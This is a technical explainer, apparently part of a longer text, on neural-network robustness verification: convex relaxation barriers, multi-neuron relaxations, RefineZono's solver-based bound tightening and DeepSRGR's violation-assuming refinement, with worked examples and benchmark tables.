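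On a digit classifier with 95% accuracy, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that no change of up to 8% per pixel makes the network classify a particular 3 as a 4, with the pixels near the border held fixed. At 12%, it had not finished after four hours. Ehlers also tested a disturbance that imitates a stain on paper, in which the changes to neighbouring pixels may differ by at most 5%. That proof took about nine minutes. An LP can include this condition directly because it is a set of linear inequalities, whereas the last step of DeepPoly treats each input as varying independently.

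### The convex relaxation barrier

An LP solver makes full use of the triangles, so it is natural to ask how many false alarms remain when it has the best possible bounds as well. Salman and colleagues answered this for a large class of verifiers. Each verifier in the class replaces every activation equation y = σ(z) with two inequalities,

σ_low(z) ≤ y ≤ σ_up(z),

where σ_low is convex and σ_up is concave, and then bounds the margin. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and the triangle LP all fit this description. They differ in which functions they choose and in how thoroughly they solve the resulting problem. The tightest choice is the largest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it, and for ReLU that choice is the triangle.

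Salman and colleagues proved that this limit also applies to an earlier method by Dvijotham and colleagues, which had seemed to avoid it by taking the dual of the original problem with the activation functions left intact. For ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, this dual gives the same bound as the best layer-wise relaxation. The dual moves each equation into the objective with a weight, so each neuron contributes the minimum of a linear expression in z and σ(z) over the graph of σ. A linear expression has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, so for ReLU the dual implicitly uses the triangle.

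Salman and colleagues measured how loose the bound is in practice, which the theorem leaves open. They solved two LPs per hidden neuron to get the tightest l and u available within the framework, and then one more LP per rival class. They ran the experiments on a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes, using more than 22 CPU-years in total. For comparison, they used a fast dual method by Wong and Kolter, which resembles back-substitution, and a MILP solver with a one-hour limit. They also ran PGD, an attack that follows the network's gradient in search of a violation.

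The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns show the share of test images for which each method found no proof, including images that the network misclassifies to begin with.

| Training | Radius | Violation known | No proof: MILP | No proof: best layer-wise LP | No proof: fast dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
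| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On relaxed bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| On relaxed bounds | 0.3 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

These figures come close to measuring false alarms directly. In the first row, MILP proved robustness for all but 13.5% of the images and the best LP for all but 26.4%. So at least 12.9% of the test images are robust, but the best LP can't prove it. In the fourth row, MILP settled every image, and the share of false alarms is 2.8%.

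Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest radius they could certify on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the smallest radius at which PGD found a violation was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. The factor was 1.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and below 1.5 on MNIST networks trained on relaxed bounds. The true limit lies between the two radii, so a weak attack could explain part of the gap. However, on the network with ordinary training at radius 0.02, PGD found violations for 10.06% of the images and MILP for 10.16%, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the relaxation.

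Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to any verifier that relaxes each activation separately over an interval [l, u], however cleverly it chooses lines or solves the LP. It leaves out verifiers that

- split cases, such as Planet, MILP and branch and bound,
- relate several neurons of a layer to each other, as semidefinite relaxations do,
- relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, or
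- compute l and u under the assumption that a violation exists.

Training can help despite the barrier. The LP is nearly exact for the networks in the last two rows of the table, which were trained to have tight relaxed bounds. However, the network used at radius 0.3 misclassifies 39% of the unmodified test images.

### Relaxing the weighted sum together with the ReLU

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it relates the neuron's output y to its full input vector x. The triangle relates y only to the single number z = w·x + b, so it allows the same outputs for all inputs x that give the same z. The new relaxation is the convex hull of all points (x, y) with y = max(0, w·x + b) and x in a box, and it can allow different outputs for those inputs.

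On the example network, the first ReLU computes max(0, x1 − x2) over the square. Their formula gives two upper bounds:

y1 ≤ x1 + 1 and y1 ≤ 1 − x2.

Both are easy to check. Since x2 is at least −1, the difference x1 − x2 is at most x1 + 1, and since x1 is at most 1, it is at most 1 − x2. The average of the two bounds is 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1, which is the triangle's upper line. The triangle thus keeps only the average of two stronger inequalities. With the first of them,

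y2 − y1 ≥ (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − (x1 + 1) = x2 + 1.5 ≥ 0.5,

so the false alarm disappears without any splitting, and the bound equals the true minimum.

In general, let L_i be the end of input i's range that makes the weighted sum smallest and U_i the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the weighted sum, including b, with the inputs in I at L_i and all others at U_i. Each upper bound has the form

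y ≤ Σ over i in I of w_i·(x_i − L_i) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h),

where ℓ(I) is not negative but becomes negative if input h joins I. A neuron with d inputs can have up to ⌈d/2⌉ times the binomial coefficient of d over ⌈d/2⌉ such bounds. That is 2 for d = 2 and about 5·10^30 for d = 100.

A verifier can't list all these bounds, but it can find the tightest one at a given point (x, y) by sorting. For each input, it computes how far x_i has moved from L_i towards U_i, as a fraction of the range. It then adds inputs to I in increasing order of this fraction for as long as ℓ(I) stays non-negative. The next input in that order is h. At the LP solution for the example network, x1 has moved 0% of the way and x2 has moved 100%, so the procedure puts x1 in I, sets h to x2 and returns y1 ≤ x1 + 1. The right side equals 0 at this point, which rules out the LP's value of 1 for y1. Tjandraatmadja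 and colleagues show that replacing the sort with a selection method lets the search run in linear time.

They built two verifiers on this. For every bound it computes, OptC2V solves the triangle LP, then three times adds the most violated bound for each earlier neuron and solves again. FastC2V runs DeepPoly, reconstructs the point that attains the DeepPoly bound, replaces any upper line for which the search finds a violated bound, and runs the substitution again. The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each verifier proved robust, with the average time per image. The fully connected networks are labeled by number of layers and neurons per layer.

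| Method | MNIST 6×100, radius 0.026 | MNIST 9×200, radius 0.015 | MNIST small conv., radius 0.12 | MNIST large conv., radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10 small conv., radius 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| Triangle LP | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
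| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| No violation found | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 | 482 |

On the 9×200 network, the triangle LP verified 48 more images than DeepPoly but took 47 minutes per image. FastC2V verified 133 more than DeepPoly in under a minute, even though it keeps only two linear bounds per neuron. It beat the triangle LP on every network here except the large convolutional one, which was trained with verification in mind.

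Even with these gains, OptC2V proved only 429 of the 842 images without a known violation on the 6×100 network. One reason it did not prove more is that the hull assumes the neuron's inputs fill a box. This is exact for the first layer of the example network, but the inputs to deeper neurons depend on each other, so the box allows combinations that never occur.

A sparse dual solver can handle the large number of inequalities without a general LP solver. In the dual, each inequality has its own weight, which is zero if the inequality doesn't affect the optimum. The solver stores weights only for the inequalities that the search procedure has already returned and improves them with gradient steps. This method suits graphics processors much better than the usual LP algorithms do.

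### Relaxing several neurons together

Another way past the barrier is to relate neurons within a layer. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019), relax k ReLUs jointly and call the method k-ReLU. Their verifier, kPoly, combines it with DeepPoly.

They illustrate it with a network whose first layer also appeared above: p = ReLU(x1 + x2) and q = ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Write s and t for the two ReLU inputs. Each ranges over [−2, 2], but s and t cannot both be large, because s + t = 2·x1 is at most 2. In fact all four combinations s + t, s − t, t − s and −s − t are at most 2. From these facts the method derives

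2p + 2q − s − t ≤ 2.

The left side is s + t if both neurons are active, s − t if only the first is active, t − s if only the second is active, and −s − t if both are inactive. Each of these is at most 2, so the inequality holds for all actual outputs, but no pair of separate triangles implies it.

Substituting s + t = 2·x1 gives p + q ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2. This is the true maximum, whereas DeepPoly's bound was 3. In the illustration, a later neuron computes p + 2q. DeepPoly and the LP with triangles both bound it by 5. The joint inequality lowers the bound to 4, which is also exact.

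For a group of k neurons, kPoly uses DeepPoly to compute an upper bound on each of the 3^k − 1 sums of the neurons' inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. It then restricts the resulting shape to each of the 2^k combinations of neuron states and computes the convex hull of all the pieces. The computation grows quickly with k, so kPoly computes exact hulls only for k = 2 and k = 3 and covers larger groups with overlapping small ones. It groups the neurons with the largest triangles together because their bounds have the most room to tighten.

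Singh and colleagues measured the effect on the 9×200 MNIST network by computing the volume of the box around its ten output scores. The volume was 4.5·10^14 with triangles, 5.1·10^7 with pairs and 3.0·10^5 with triples. Because the box has ten dimensions, the difference in volume is much larger than the difference in side length. If all ten sides were equal, the length of each would fall from about 29 to 5.9 and then to 3.5, which is still a large improvement.

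kPoly and OptC2V produce similar numbers of proofs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues list 441 proofs for kPoly on the 6×100 network, 506 on 9×200, 347 on the small MNIST convolutional network, 736 on the large one and 399 on CIFAR-10. OptC2V proved more on three of the five. On the large MNIST network, kPoly's 736 proofs were slightly fewer than the 743 from the plain triangle LP. This fits the assessment that NeurIPS (2019) published with the kPoly paper. NeurIPS accepted the work but complained that it mainly tested networks without robust training and that the gain on the one robust MNIST network was marginal.

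The two kinds of tightening remove different errors. On the example network, kPoly would leave the bound at −0.5, because it groups only uncertain neurons and this network has only one. The hull over separate inputs can't produce an inequality that contains both p and q. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two.

### Faster hulls

The computation needed for hulls limits how many neurons a verifier can group. PRIMA, kPoly's successor, computes approximate hulls in polynomial time and handles activation functions other than ReLU. *ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) presents WraLU, a method that avoids general hull algorithms. It uses ReLU's linear pieces as the lower faces of the enclosing shape and builds each upper face next to a lower one.

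Ma, Wang and Bai (2025), in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*, extended this to sigmoid, tanh, max-pooling and other functions with a method called WraAct. They report that WraLU is efficient up to about four dimensions and WraAct can enclose an eight-dimensional hull within ten seconds. On their benchmark of 100 samples, adding these constraints raised the number proved from under 10 with single-neuron relaxations to over 40, and WraAct proved up to 20 more samples than PRIMA. Both gains are best cases, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

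Researchers also still study exact hulls for special networks. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) fully describes the hull of one neuron in a binarized network, whose neurons output only −1 or 1. The description has an inequality for every subset of the neuron's inputs with non-zero weight, so the number of inequalities grows exponentially, as it does for ReLU.

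### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that relaxing larger groups of neurons together does not eventually remove all false alarms. They considered an idealised verifier that computes the exact convex hull of each whole layer, which takes more computation than any practical tool can manage, and found a small network on which even this verifier raises a false alarm.

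The network takes two inputs from [−1, 1] and computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

A second stage, which further ReLUs can express, outputs |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The first stage can produce (2, 0), at x1 = x2 = −1, and (0, 2), at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. Their midpoint (1, 1) therefore lies in the convex hull, but the network never produces it, because whenever u1 and u2 are both positive their sum is −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1. The true minimum of the output is 1, but the relaxation includes (1, 1), where the output is 0. Scaling up the last layer can make this error arbitrarily large.

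Relaxing several layers together doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a verifier can take the exact hull of any block of consecutive layers that makes up at most a fixed fraction of the network, say 99%. Mao and colleagues show that the error returns if enough identity layers are inserted between the two stages that no block can span both. Only the hull of the entire network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. They propose calling this limit the "universal convex barrier".

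Joint relaxations do have a real advantage in what they can represent. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examined which functions have at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For functions of one variable, the triangle and DeepPoly can handle every convex piecewise linear function. With two variables the triangle fails even on max(x1, x2): no ReLU network that computes it has exact triangle bounds. Mao and colleagues show that a hull over the separate inputs of a single ReLU is enough for this function. On x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with inputs in [0, 1], the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 and the hull gives the correct value, 1. (They count this as a multi-neuron relaxation because several inputs appear in it. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call the same kind of relaxation single-neuron because only one ReLU does.)

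For general networks, Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier has to combine convex relaxations with case splitting. They prove that, in the worst order of splitting, branch and bound with exact layer hulls never needs more cases than branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. The comparison assumes that a single-neuron verifier closes a case only when no uncertain neurons remain. Robustness tools can stop much sooner, as soon as the bound on the margin is positive, so the practical advantage may be smaller. Mao and colleagues also write that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations, but their reference list includes a 2022 paper by Ferrari and colleagues on branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations.

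## RefineZono: tightening neuron bounds with a solver before continuing

In *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) combined MILP with fast relaxations in RefineZono, a tool that uses most of its exact computation to narrow the ranges of individual neurons. RefineZono analyzes the network layer by layer, from input to output. At each layer, it computes an initial range [l, u] for every neuron using DeepZ's zonotopes. A solver then narrows these ranges, and the zonotope analysis uses the narrower ranges when it continues to the next layer.

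Narrower ranges help because DeepZ encloses an uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines whose vertical distance is −l·u/(u − l). This distance shrinks when either end of the range moves towards zero. With u = 1, raising l from −1.5 to −1 cuts the distance from 0.6 to 0.5 and the area between the lines from 1.5 to 1. If the solver shows that the range doesn't contain zero, the neuron is no longer uncertain and its ReLU adds no error. Less error reaches later layers, so their first ranges tend to be tighter.

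Narrowing every range in a layer with p neurons means solving 2p optimisation problems, a minimum and a maximum for each neuron. In the early layers, RefineZono encodes all ReLUs up to that point exactly, as a MILP, so with enough time the solver returns the true range. The number of integer variables grows with every layer, so in deeper layers RefineZono switches to an LP with the triangle relaxation, and it can use zonotopes alone for the last layers. The first layer needs no solver because the computed range of a weighted sum over a box is already exact.

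### A two-layer example

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs in [0, 1]:

p = ReLU(x1 + x2), q = ReLU(x1 − x2)
z1 = p − q + 1, z2 = p − q − 1
r1 = ReLU(z1), r2 = ReLU(z2)
o1 = 2·r1 + r2 + 1.25, o2 = r1 − r2 + 1

The task is to prove that o1 > o2 for all inputs. (The original network also applies ReLU to both outputs, which changes nothing because they are always positive.)

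Since x1 + x2 is never negative, p is exact. The difference x1 − x2 ranges over [−1, 1], so DeepZ places q between 0.5·(x1 − x2) and 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5. This gives z1 the range [0.5, 3] and z2 the range [−1.5, 1].

The lower bounds on z1 and z2 are both too low by 0.5. The true value of p − q is 2·x2 when x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 otherwise, so it never drops below 0. The MILP solver raises the bounds to 1 and −1. The sign of z2 is still uncertain, but the linear bounds on its ReLU are now closer together.

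RefineZono then bounds the two outputs with an LP. In the LP, r1 = z1 ≥ 1 and r2 ≥ 0, so

o1 ≥ 2·1 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25.

The triangle relaxation also includes r2 ≥ z2, and z2 = z1 − 2, so

o2 ≤ z1 − (z1 − 2) + 1 = 3.

The lowest possible o1 exceeds the highest possible o2, which completes the proof. DeepZ without refinement gives o1 ≥ 1.65 and o2 ≤ 3.6, so it cannot prove that o1 exceeds o2.

Neither solver step is enough alone. The LP gives only o1 ≥ 2.25 without the MILP. If the LP is omitted instead, the zonotope expression for o1 gives a lower bound of 1.5 (the paper prints 1.75), which is worse than the 1.65 from before the refinement. The bound gets worse because the new parallel lines fit ReLU on [−1, 1], but the zonotope expression for z2 still allows values down to −1.5, where the new lower line is further from ReLU than the old one. RefineZono keeps the narrowed interval alongside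 the expression, so the LP can use it.

The example shows how refinement works, but it isn't a hard case. DeepPoly proves it without a solver by back-substituting the margin, r1 + 2·r2 + 0.25, as one expression, which gives a lower bound of 0.75.

This kind of refinement can't help on the small network that Yang and colleagues use, because the only uncertain neuron there receives x1 − x2, whose range of [−2, 2] is already exact. To narrow that range, a verifier has to assume something more than the input ball, for instance that a violation exists, as DeepSRGR does.

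### Time limits and the choice of neurons

While minimising a neuron's value, a MILP solver tracks the smallest value it has found so far and a lower bound on the true minimum, which lies between the two. When time runs out, RefineZono uses the lower bound. For example, suppose the solver stopped on z2 with a solution at −0.9 and a lower bound of −1.2. RefineZono would continue with −1.2, which is looser than the true minimum of −1 but still valid, and tighter than the initial bound of −1.5.

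According to the documentation of *ERAN*, the ETH Zurich toolkit that contains RefineZono, ERAN's protection against rounding errors doesn't extend to the LP and MILP solver. Results also vary with processor speed because of the time limits.

Spending the same effort on every neuron would be slow even with time limits, so RefineZono ranks them. It first drops the neurons whose upper bound is zero or less, since ReLU sets their values to zero anyway. It ranks the rest once by width, u − l, and once by the sum of the absolute weights on their connections to the next layer, with the largest values first in both rankings. It then adds each neuron's two ranks and refines the neurons with the smallest sums first. A wide range leaves more room for improvement, and large weights pass on more of the error.

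The neurons at the top of the ranking get a time limit of T per problem. A second group gets a limit of β times the average time the solver needed for the first. On the fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues set T to one second and β to 0.5, and the second group contained all remaining candidates. They used MILP in layers 2 to 4 and LP in later layers. The fully connected CIFAR-10 network has more inputs, which makes each problem harder, so they raised T to six seconds. Convolutional layers had too many candidates, so in convolutional networks they refined only the fully connected layers, with limits of 10 or 15 seconds.

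One experiment tested the ranking by reversing it on the 9×200 MNIST network, so that the neurons ranked least important were refined first. The analysis took about as long and proved two fewer images robust. This is weak evidence because it comes from one network and at most 100 images. The reversed version also still refines every candidate neuron and changes only how the time is divided among them, so the experiment doesn't measure how much precision a verifier would lose by skipping the low-ranked neurons.

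### What the refinement gained in 2019

The evaluation used the same test images as DeepPoly's evaluation. The table shows the share of images each tool proved robust and its average time per image. DiffAI is a training method that makes networks easier to verify.

| Network | Radius | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100, DiffAI | 0.07 | 38% (0.6 s) | 53% (0.3 s) | 53% (381 s) |
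| MNIST 6×100 | 0.02 | 31% (0.6 s) | 47% (0.2 s) | 67% (194 s) |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.02 | 28% (1.0 s) | 44% (0.3 s) | 59% (246 s) |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 13% (1.8 s) | 32% (0.5 s) | 39% (567 s) |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 12% (3.7 s) | 30% (0.9 s) | 38% (826 s) |
| MNIST small conv. | 0.12 | 7% (1.4 s) | 13% (6.0 s) | 21% (748 s) |
| MNIST large conv., DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% (7 s) | 78% (61 s) | 80% (193 s) |
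| MNIST largest conv., DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% (133 s) | 97% (400 s) | 97% (665 s) |
| CIFAR-10 6×100 | 0.0012 | 31% (4.0 s) | 46% (0.6 s) | 46% (765 s) |
| CIFAR-10 small conv., DiffAI | 0.03 | 17% (5.8 s) | 21% (20 s) | 21% (550 s) |

On the 6×100 MNIST network, RefineZono proved 67% of the images and DeepPoly proved 47%, but RefineZono took almost a thousand times as long. On four of the ten networks it proved no more than DeepPoly. Three of those four were trained with DiffAI, and on the only other DiffAI network the gain was two percentage points. RefineZono was therefore useful mainly on MNIST networks with ordinary training.

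RefineZono starts from DeepZ, which is usually weaker than DeepPoly, so comparing RefineZono with DeepPoly understates what the solver contributes. Compared with DeepZ, refinement more than doubled the number of proofs on the 6×100 network and tripled it on the 9×200 network.

Running time depends more on how many neurons are left to refine than on the network's size. The large convolutional MNIST network has 34,688 neurons and took 193 seconds per image, while the small one, with 3,604 neurons, took 748 seconds with the same solver settings and a smaller radius. The large network was trained with DiffAI, which leaves few neurons to refine, and the solver handles those quickly.

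The paper suggested that refinement would work better on top of DeepPoly, whose lines also depend on l and u. Later the same year, the kPoly verifier combined the two. It narrows neuron ranges with an LP, as RefineZono does in deeper layers, but adds its joint constraints to that LP. Singh and colleagues compared the three tools on the correctly classified images among the first 1,000. RefineZono proved 312 images robust on 6×100, at the larger radius of 0.026, and 316 on 9×200, more than DeepPoly but well short of kPoly on both networks. kPoly was also faster than RefineZono on eight of the nine networks. On the large, robustly trained convolutional networks, RefineZono proved fewer images than even plain DeepPoly, with 648 against 711 on MNIST and 305 against 421 on CIFAR-10. So the choice of starting relaxation can matter more than the refinement.

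### Which bounds to give a complete MILP check

RefineZono can also run as a complete verifier, in which case it runs DeepZ once over the whole network and, if DeepZ fails, encodes the network and the violation as one MILP. The MILP needs the bounds l and u for every neuron. Loose bounds make it harder to solve because they add integer variables and weaken the relaxations that the solver uses to discard cases.

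Singh and colleagues compared three sources for these bounds on a 3×50 MNIST network at radius 0.03. Every version is complete, so all three proved the same 85% of the images. The average time per image was 28 seconds with zonotope bounds, 35 seconds with LP bounds and 123 seconds with intervals. Intervals are the fastest to compute, but they leave the MILP solver with a much harder problem. LP bounds are slow to compute because they require solving two LPs per neuron.

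The difference between 28 and 35 seconds is small, so either method is reasonable on a network this size. The choice matters more on larger networks. On 9×200, computing LP bounds took over 20 minutes per image before any MILP solving, while RefineZono's incomplete analysis averaged 14 minutes in total.

The other test of complete verification used a collision-avoidance network with six layers of 50 neurons and only five inputs, few enough to make splitting the input region practical. Singh and colleagues divided the region into 6,300 equal pieces, and RefineZono proved the required property on all of them in 227 seconds, more than four times as fast as the best earlier verifier for these networks.

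### Encoding only a few neurons exactly

RefineZono's MILPs contain every uncertain ReLU up to the current layer, and the solver stops at a time limit if it hasn't finished. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) use smaller MILPs in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*. They also compute ranges layer by layer, but each MILP encodes only some ReLUs exactly and uses the triangle relaxation for the others. On fully connected MNIST networks, they encode 48 ReLUs exactly when bounding a neuron in layer 2, 21 to 24 in layer 3 and 11 to 14 in layer 4.

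They compared this with a full MILP on one output of a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs, for a single image. The full MILP gave worse bounds than the small problems at every time limit they tried, up to 2,000 seconds, and the small problems were more than ten times as fast. Stopping a full MILP early still gives sound bounds, but it seems to be a poor use of time.

The result then depends on which ReLUs are encoded exactly. An earlier method of this kind multiplied the width of a neuron's range by the absolute value of its weight. This resembles RefineZono's ranking, although RefineZono uses its ranking to decide which ranges to narrow. Liao and colleagues instead solve one LP that uses the triangle relaxation for every ReLU, then measure each ReLU's error at the solution. For a neuron in the layer just before the target, the score is its weight times the difference between its output y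 in the LP solution and the correct value ReLU(z).

The two-layer example shows why this works better than width. Minimising z1 = p − q + 1 with the LP gives x1 = x2 = 0 and q = 0.5, but the real value of q there is 0. The score is 0.5 in absolute value, and encoding q exactly raises the lower bound by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. Maximising z1 gives q its real value, so the score is 0, and an exact encoding would change nothing because the upper bound of 3 is already right. The width of q's input range is 2 in both cases.

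Liao and colleagues prove that a neuron's score is never smaller than the improvement from encoding that neuron alone exactly. In the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network, encoding 4 neurons chosen by this score narrowed the average range as much as encoding 24 chosen by width times weight. On a small MNIST network, they also found that the ranges in layer 3 were much narrower when they had bounded layer 2 with MILPs rather than plain LPs.

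Their verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and then applies the small MILPs to the images that remain undecided. The next table shows the share of the first 100 images that each tool left undecided and the average time per image. Refined β-CROWN is a variant that uses full MILPs to compute precise ranges for early neurons before it starts branch and bound.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, limit 2,000 s | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
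|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 50% (1,002 s) | too large | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 16,634 ReLUs | 20% (373 s) | too large | 11% (417 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 0% (2 s) | not run | 0% (2 s) |

On the first two networks, both tools that use a solver to narrow the early ranges left far fewer images undecided than plain branch and bound, and took less than a tenth of the time. But Liao and colleagues deliberately picked networks on which branch and bound struggles. There was no difference on the ResNet, whose training made it easy to verify.

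The network called 5×100 appears to be the 6×100 network from the earlier tables, with the output layer not counted. On this network, at radius 0.026, Hybrid MILP proved 77 of the first 100 images robust, while RefineZono had proved 312 of the first 1,000. Some of that improvement must come from newer hardware and from α,β-CROWN, but α,β-CROWN alone proved only 40.

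## DeepSRGR: how assuming a violation tightens the bounds

RefineZono and the small MILPs of Liao and colleagues compute neuron ranges that hold for every input in the ball. A verifier looking for a violation only needs ranges that hold for the inputs that violate the property, and these ranges can be much narrower.

Yang and colleagues' tool, DeepSRGR, computes these narrower ranges. It assumes that a particular rival class scores at least as high as the correct one. An LP solver then computes the ranges that the inputs and uncertain neurons can take under this assumption, and DeepPoly runs again with those ranges. If the new bounds contradict the assumption, the rival cannot score that high. Planet had already included the violation when tightening its neuron bounds, but DeepSRGR makes this step central, alternating it with DeepPoly in a loop.

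### The algorithm

Let c be the correct class and y_c its score. DeepSRGR proceeds as follows.

1. Run DeepPoly on the whole ball and record which neurons are uncertain.
2. List every rival t for which DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin y_c − y_t is zero or negative. If there are none, the network is robust.
3. Take a rival t from the list. Combine the linear constraints from DeepPoly with y_c − y_t ≤ 0, which states that t wins. For every rival s that an earlier pass through this loop has excluded, also add y_c − y_s ≥ 0.
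4. If no point satisfies all the constraints, t cannot win, so go back to step 3 with the next rival.
5. Otherwise, minimise and maximise each network input and the value entering each uncertain neuron, subject to the same constraints.
6. If a neuron's new lower bound is at least 0, fix it as active. If its new upper bound is at most 0, fix it as inactive.
7. Run DeepPoly again on the box of new input ranges, with the new neuron ranges and the fixed states. If the lower bound on y_c − y_t is now positive, t cannot win. If not, add the violation constraints to the new encoding and return to step 4.

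The network is robust if DeepSRGR excludes every rival on the list. If any rival remains after a set number of rounds (five in most of the experiments), DeepSRGR returns "unknown".

For each rival, DeepSRGR starts again from the first DeepPoly run. A range computed on the assumption that a 3 beats the correct digit may not hold for inputs where an 8 does, so it can't be reused for the 8. DeepSRGR carries over only the fact that an earlier rival never wins.

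Step 5 takes two LPs per input and two per uncertain neuron. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and 200 uncertain neurons, that is 1,968 LPs per round for a single rival. They don't depend on each other's results, so they can run in parallel.

### The proof on the example network

On the example network, the first DeepPoly run left a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin y2 − y1, so DeepSRGR adds y2 − y1 ≤ 0. Only inputs in the small triangle where x1 + 3·x2 + 3 ≤ 0 can satisfy this together with DeepPoly's bounds. The triangle's corners are (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, −2/3). A linear expression takes its smallest and largest values at corners, so the LPs return

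x1 ∈ [−1, 0], x2 ∈ [−1, −2/3], x3 ∈ [−1/3, 1].

The range of x3 still contains zero, so the neuron remains uncertain, but DeepPoly can now draw much closer lines around it.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| Range of x2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, −2/3] |
| Range of x3 | [−2, 2] | [−1/3, 1] |
| Upper line on y1 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | 0.75·x3 + 0.25 |
| Lower line on y1 | 0 | x3 |
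| Lower bound on the margin | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Back-substitution with the new upper line gives

y2 − y1 ≥ (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − (0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.25)
= 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 2.25.

The minimum is again at x1 = x2 = −1, where the expression equals −0.25 − 1.75 + 2.25 = 0.25. Any violating input would therefore have a margin of at least 0.25. But a violating input has a margin of zero or less by definition, so none exists, and one round of refinement is enough to prove the network robust.

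The bound of 0.25 applies only to the new box. For the rest of the square, the proof shows only that the margin is positive.

In this example the new input ranges would have been enough, because x1 − x2 ranges over exactly [−1/3, 1] on the new box. In other cases, the LPs for neurons can give tighter bounds than the new input ranges do. Suppose the network had another neuron, with input x1 + 3·x2 + 2.5. Over the square this input ranges from −1.5 to 6.5. Over the triangle it is at most −0.5, so the LP would show that the neuron is inactive at every violation. Over the box it can be as high as 0.5, at (0, −2/3), so DeepPoly alone would leave the neuron uncertain. The second DeepPoly run therefore has to keep the ranges from the LPs instead of replacing them with its own.

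### Why one LP was not enough

A single LP with exact neuron ranges also gave −0.5 on this network. Adding y2 − y1 ≤ 0 to that LP does not raise its minimum, because the solution with margin −0.5 already satisfies the inequality. The improvement comes from rebuilding the upper line, which lowers its height at the kink from 1 to 0.25. At the corner (−1, −1), where x3 = 0 and y2 = 0.5, this raises the bound on the margin from −0.5 to 0.25.

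The range [−1/3, 1] for x3 does not hold over the whole square, since the input (1, −1) gives x3 = 2. But the margin there is 0.5, so that input is not a violation and the proof can ignore it. The convex relaxation barrier of Salman and colleagues applies to verifiers whose ranges hold for the whole ball, so it does not limit DeepSRGR.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) describes the same idea as a different minimisation problem. An ordinary verifier minimises the margin over the whole ball. On the example network this minimum is 0.5, so no valid lower bound can exceed 0.5. DeepSRGR in effect minimises the margin over only the violating inputs. If there are none, the minimum is taken over an empty set and is plus infinity by convention. Every lower bound is then valid, and the result is limited only by which bounds the verifier can derive.

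### Why the proof is sound

DeepSRGR may use neuron ranges that are wrong for some inputs in its box. With the extra neuron above, the second run would treat that neuron as inactive at (0, −2/3), where it is active. The proof is still valid because, at every stage, every real violation by rival t lies in the set Y of points that the current linear bounds and ranges allow.

After the first DeepPoly run this is true, since Y then contains everything the network can produce from the ball.

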